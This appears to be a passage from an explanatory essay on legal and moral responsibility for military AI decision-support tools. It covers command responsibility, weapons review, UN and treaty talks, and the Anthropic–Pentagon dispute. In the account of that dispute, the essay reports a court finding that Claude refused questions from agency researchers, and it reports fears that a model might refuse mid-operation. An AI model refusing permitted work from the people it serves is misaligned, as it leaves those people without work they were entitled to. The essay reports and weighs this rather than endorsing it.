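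The comparison works when the commander has some idea how reliable the source is. Gunners have fired enough shells to know the error in an artillery table, and a commander learns over months which intelligence officer tends to exaggerate. A program that was updated last week has no such history. Its errors also spread further than those of a careless analyst at one headquarters, because a bad default setting affects every headquarters that uses the software, and a second opinion from another user won't reveal it.

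Software can record what the commander saw, how old each figure was and how long the page was open, whereas a conversation beside a map table leaves only memories. The 2019 note about the Minab school did not save anybody, but because the analyst had entered it in a digital tool, investigators could ask why nobody had acted on it. Even an inaccurate program can provide this benefit, but only if the army keeps the logs and the exact version of the software and lets somebody independent examine them.

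### Can it be irresponsible to refuse AI?

Some defenders of military AI argue that an army acts irresponsibly if it refuses a tool that would reduce civilian harm. The argument has a basis in law, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. If a commander has a working program that detects people in buildings but leaves it off because of a dislike of computers, the residents have grounds for complaint. Such a program might have prevented the 2017 Mosul strike.

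Many governments expect benefits of this kind. In a 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General, states listed greater precision and a lower probability of error than humans among the opportunities of military AI, according to Bruun and colleagues. The duty depends on whether a particular tool meets these expectations. Suppose a staff overlooks civilians in 10 of 100 strikes without the tool and in 4 of 100 with it. The case for using it is then strong. But if the tool also lets the staff carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, the staff will overlook civilians in 12 of them at the same rate. The argument therefore supports using the tool to check strikes an army would have carried out anyway, but not using it to carry out more.

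The argument that it is irresponsible not to use a tool shown to reduce harm applies to one tool and one task at a time. An army might have a duty to use software that spots children in a courtyard but no duty to use software that ranks courses of action. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) likewise builds its framework for responsibility in military AI around context. Anyone who accepts the argument must also accept that it is irresponsible to keep using a tool if tests show that it increases harm. An army can't make either argument about a tool it has never tested.

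### Command responsibility and its limits

The legal meaning of "command responsibility" is narrower than the phrase suggests. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, military commanders are criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A program cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who honestly passes on a wrong estimate generally has not committed one.

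In the rocket case, the more relevant question is whether the commander committed a crime by ordering the strike. The court's statute makes a disproportionate attack a war crime when the attacker launches it knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who believed a false estimate of two deaths did not know that ten people would die. A conviction becomes harder the further the estimate fell below the actual harm and the more sincerely the commander trusted it. Bad intelligence had the same effect long before computers, but a system that quickly produces estimates that look certain could make this defence more common.

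The state remains responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. An attack without feasible precautions is a violation whether or not anyone intended harm. State responsibility seems to suit many failures of decision support better than individual guilt does, since the fault may lie in budgets, databases and training that no single commander controlled. But victims rarely have a court where they can bring a claim.

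### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules, although the United States has not ratified the treaty.

Whether the article covers decision support is unsettled. A missile is plainly a weapon, while a weather forecast is not, even if a pilot needs one to drop a bomb. A route planner looks more like the forecast. A system that nominates hundreds of buildings a day as targets is harder to classify. It does no damage itself, but it largely determines what the bombs hit, so one can reasonably call it a method of warfare. A state that reads the article narrowly could review a missile without reviewing the software that selected its target. Dorsey and Bo urge regulators and armed forces to look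 beyond autonomous weapons to the risks of decision support systems.

Even on a generous reading, the article does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the results. A review before purchase also cannot cover later software updates or newly connected databases. Reviewers would have to repeat their work whenever such a change could affect which targets the system proposes or its estimates of how many civilians are present.

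### Policy at the end of 2026

No treaty specifically regulates military decision support. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no other explicit limits on where armed forces may use AI in the steps leading to an attack. The main US directive, from 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define what is appropriate. It also refers to weapon systems, so it applies only loosely to a program that just writes plans.

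In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted ethical principles that require human responsibility for AI-enabled systems to be clearly established. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control in Britain's newer targeting plans and criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry will struggle to establish who was responsible for the harm.

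The ICRC wants binding rules on autonomous weapons and holds that humans must keep control over the use of force. It accepts that people may use the outputs of decision support systems, but holds that they must make the legal judgment themselves. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC, Austria and Pakistan maintained that existing humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States replied that human control and judgment are useful guides to compliance but not legal requirements. The disagreement matters for decision support too, because if judgment is a legal requirement, a commander who approves a target list without thinking has broken the law even if every target on it turns out to be lawful.

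The UN began discussing other military uses of AI later than autonomous weapons. For the Secretary-General's 2025 report on the subject, 31 states sent views, compared with 73 submissions for an earlier report on autonomous weapons. That December the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks; the United States, Russia and Israel voted against. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the June talks in Geneva covered systems that recommend courses of action. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. The United States did not attend, Russia opposed any binding measure, and participants reached no consensus.

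Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that most states at the meeting wanted a permanent UN process, and that the United States considers a UN role in governing AI a violation of national sovereignty. The UN has since adopted the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI for a third year running, according to the South Korean government's website (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026).

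The same two countries lead the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also bring in companies and researchers. The first summit set up an expert commission, which published its guidance, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and Kenya will host the fourth in April 2027.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons began earlier but have made little more progress. In November, states agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, via WFTV). Even a strong treaty might not cover a system that proposes a target and waits for a person to approve it.

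### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because there are so few public rules, a contract dispute became the main American argument about limits on military AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it could not agree "in good conscience".

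The Pentagon argued that private companies should not dictate how the military conducts operations. A White House spokeswoman said the armed forces would obey the Constitution, not "any woke AI company's terms of service" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation*). In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, barring its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and filed two lawsuits.

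The courts have disagreed. In August a district judge called the designation under the first law "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the court saw a weakness in the Pentagon's case because the government had kept working closely with the company it described as a threat. The judge did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wrote that article, had filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

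On 25 September an appeals court upheld the exclusion under the second law. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, by the law firm Steptoe (2026), explains that the majority read this law as not requiring bad intent. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. One judge dissented, reading the second law as requiring malice too. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s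 Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) described a rehearing as likely.

Anthropic's restriction on weapons makes sense if the model makes too many mistakes to act without a person. The same model could still be useful enough for troops to depend on it, in which case the Pentagon's fear that losing it in the middle of an operation would be dangerous also makes sense. The developer probably knows more about where its model fails, while the government answers to voters and courts for how its forces fight.

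The argument has mostly left out decision support. American forces used Claude to flag possible targets in the war against Iran, according to Lyngaas's sources. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would have prevented Claude from ranking the three courses of action in the rocket case.
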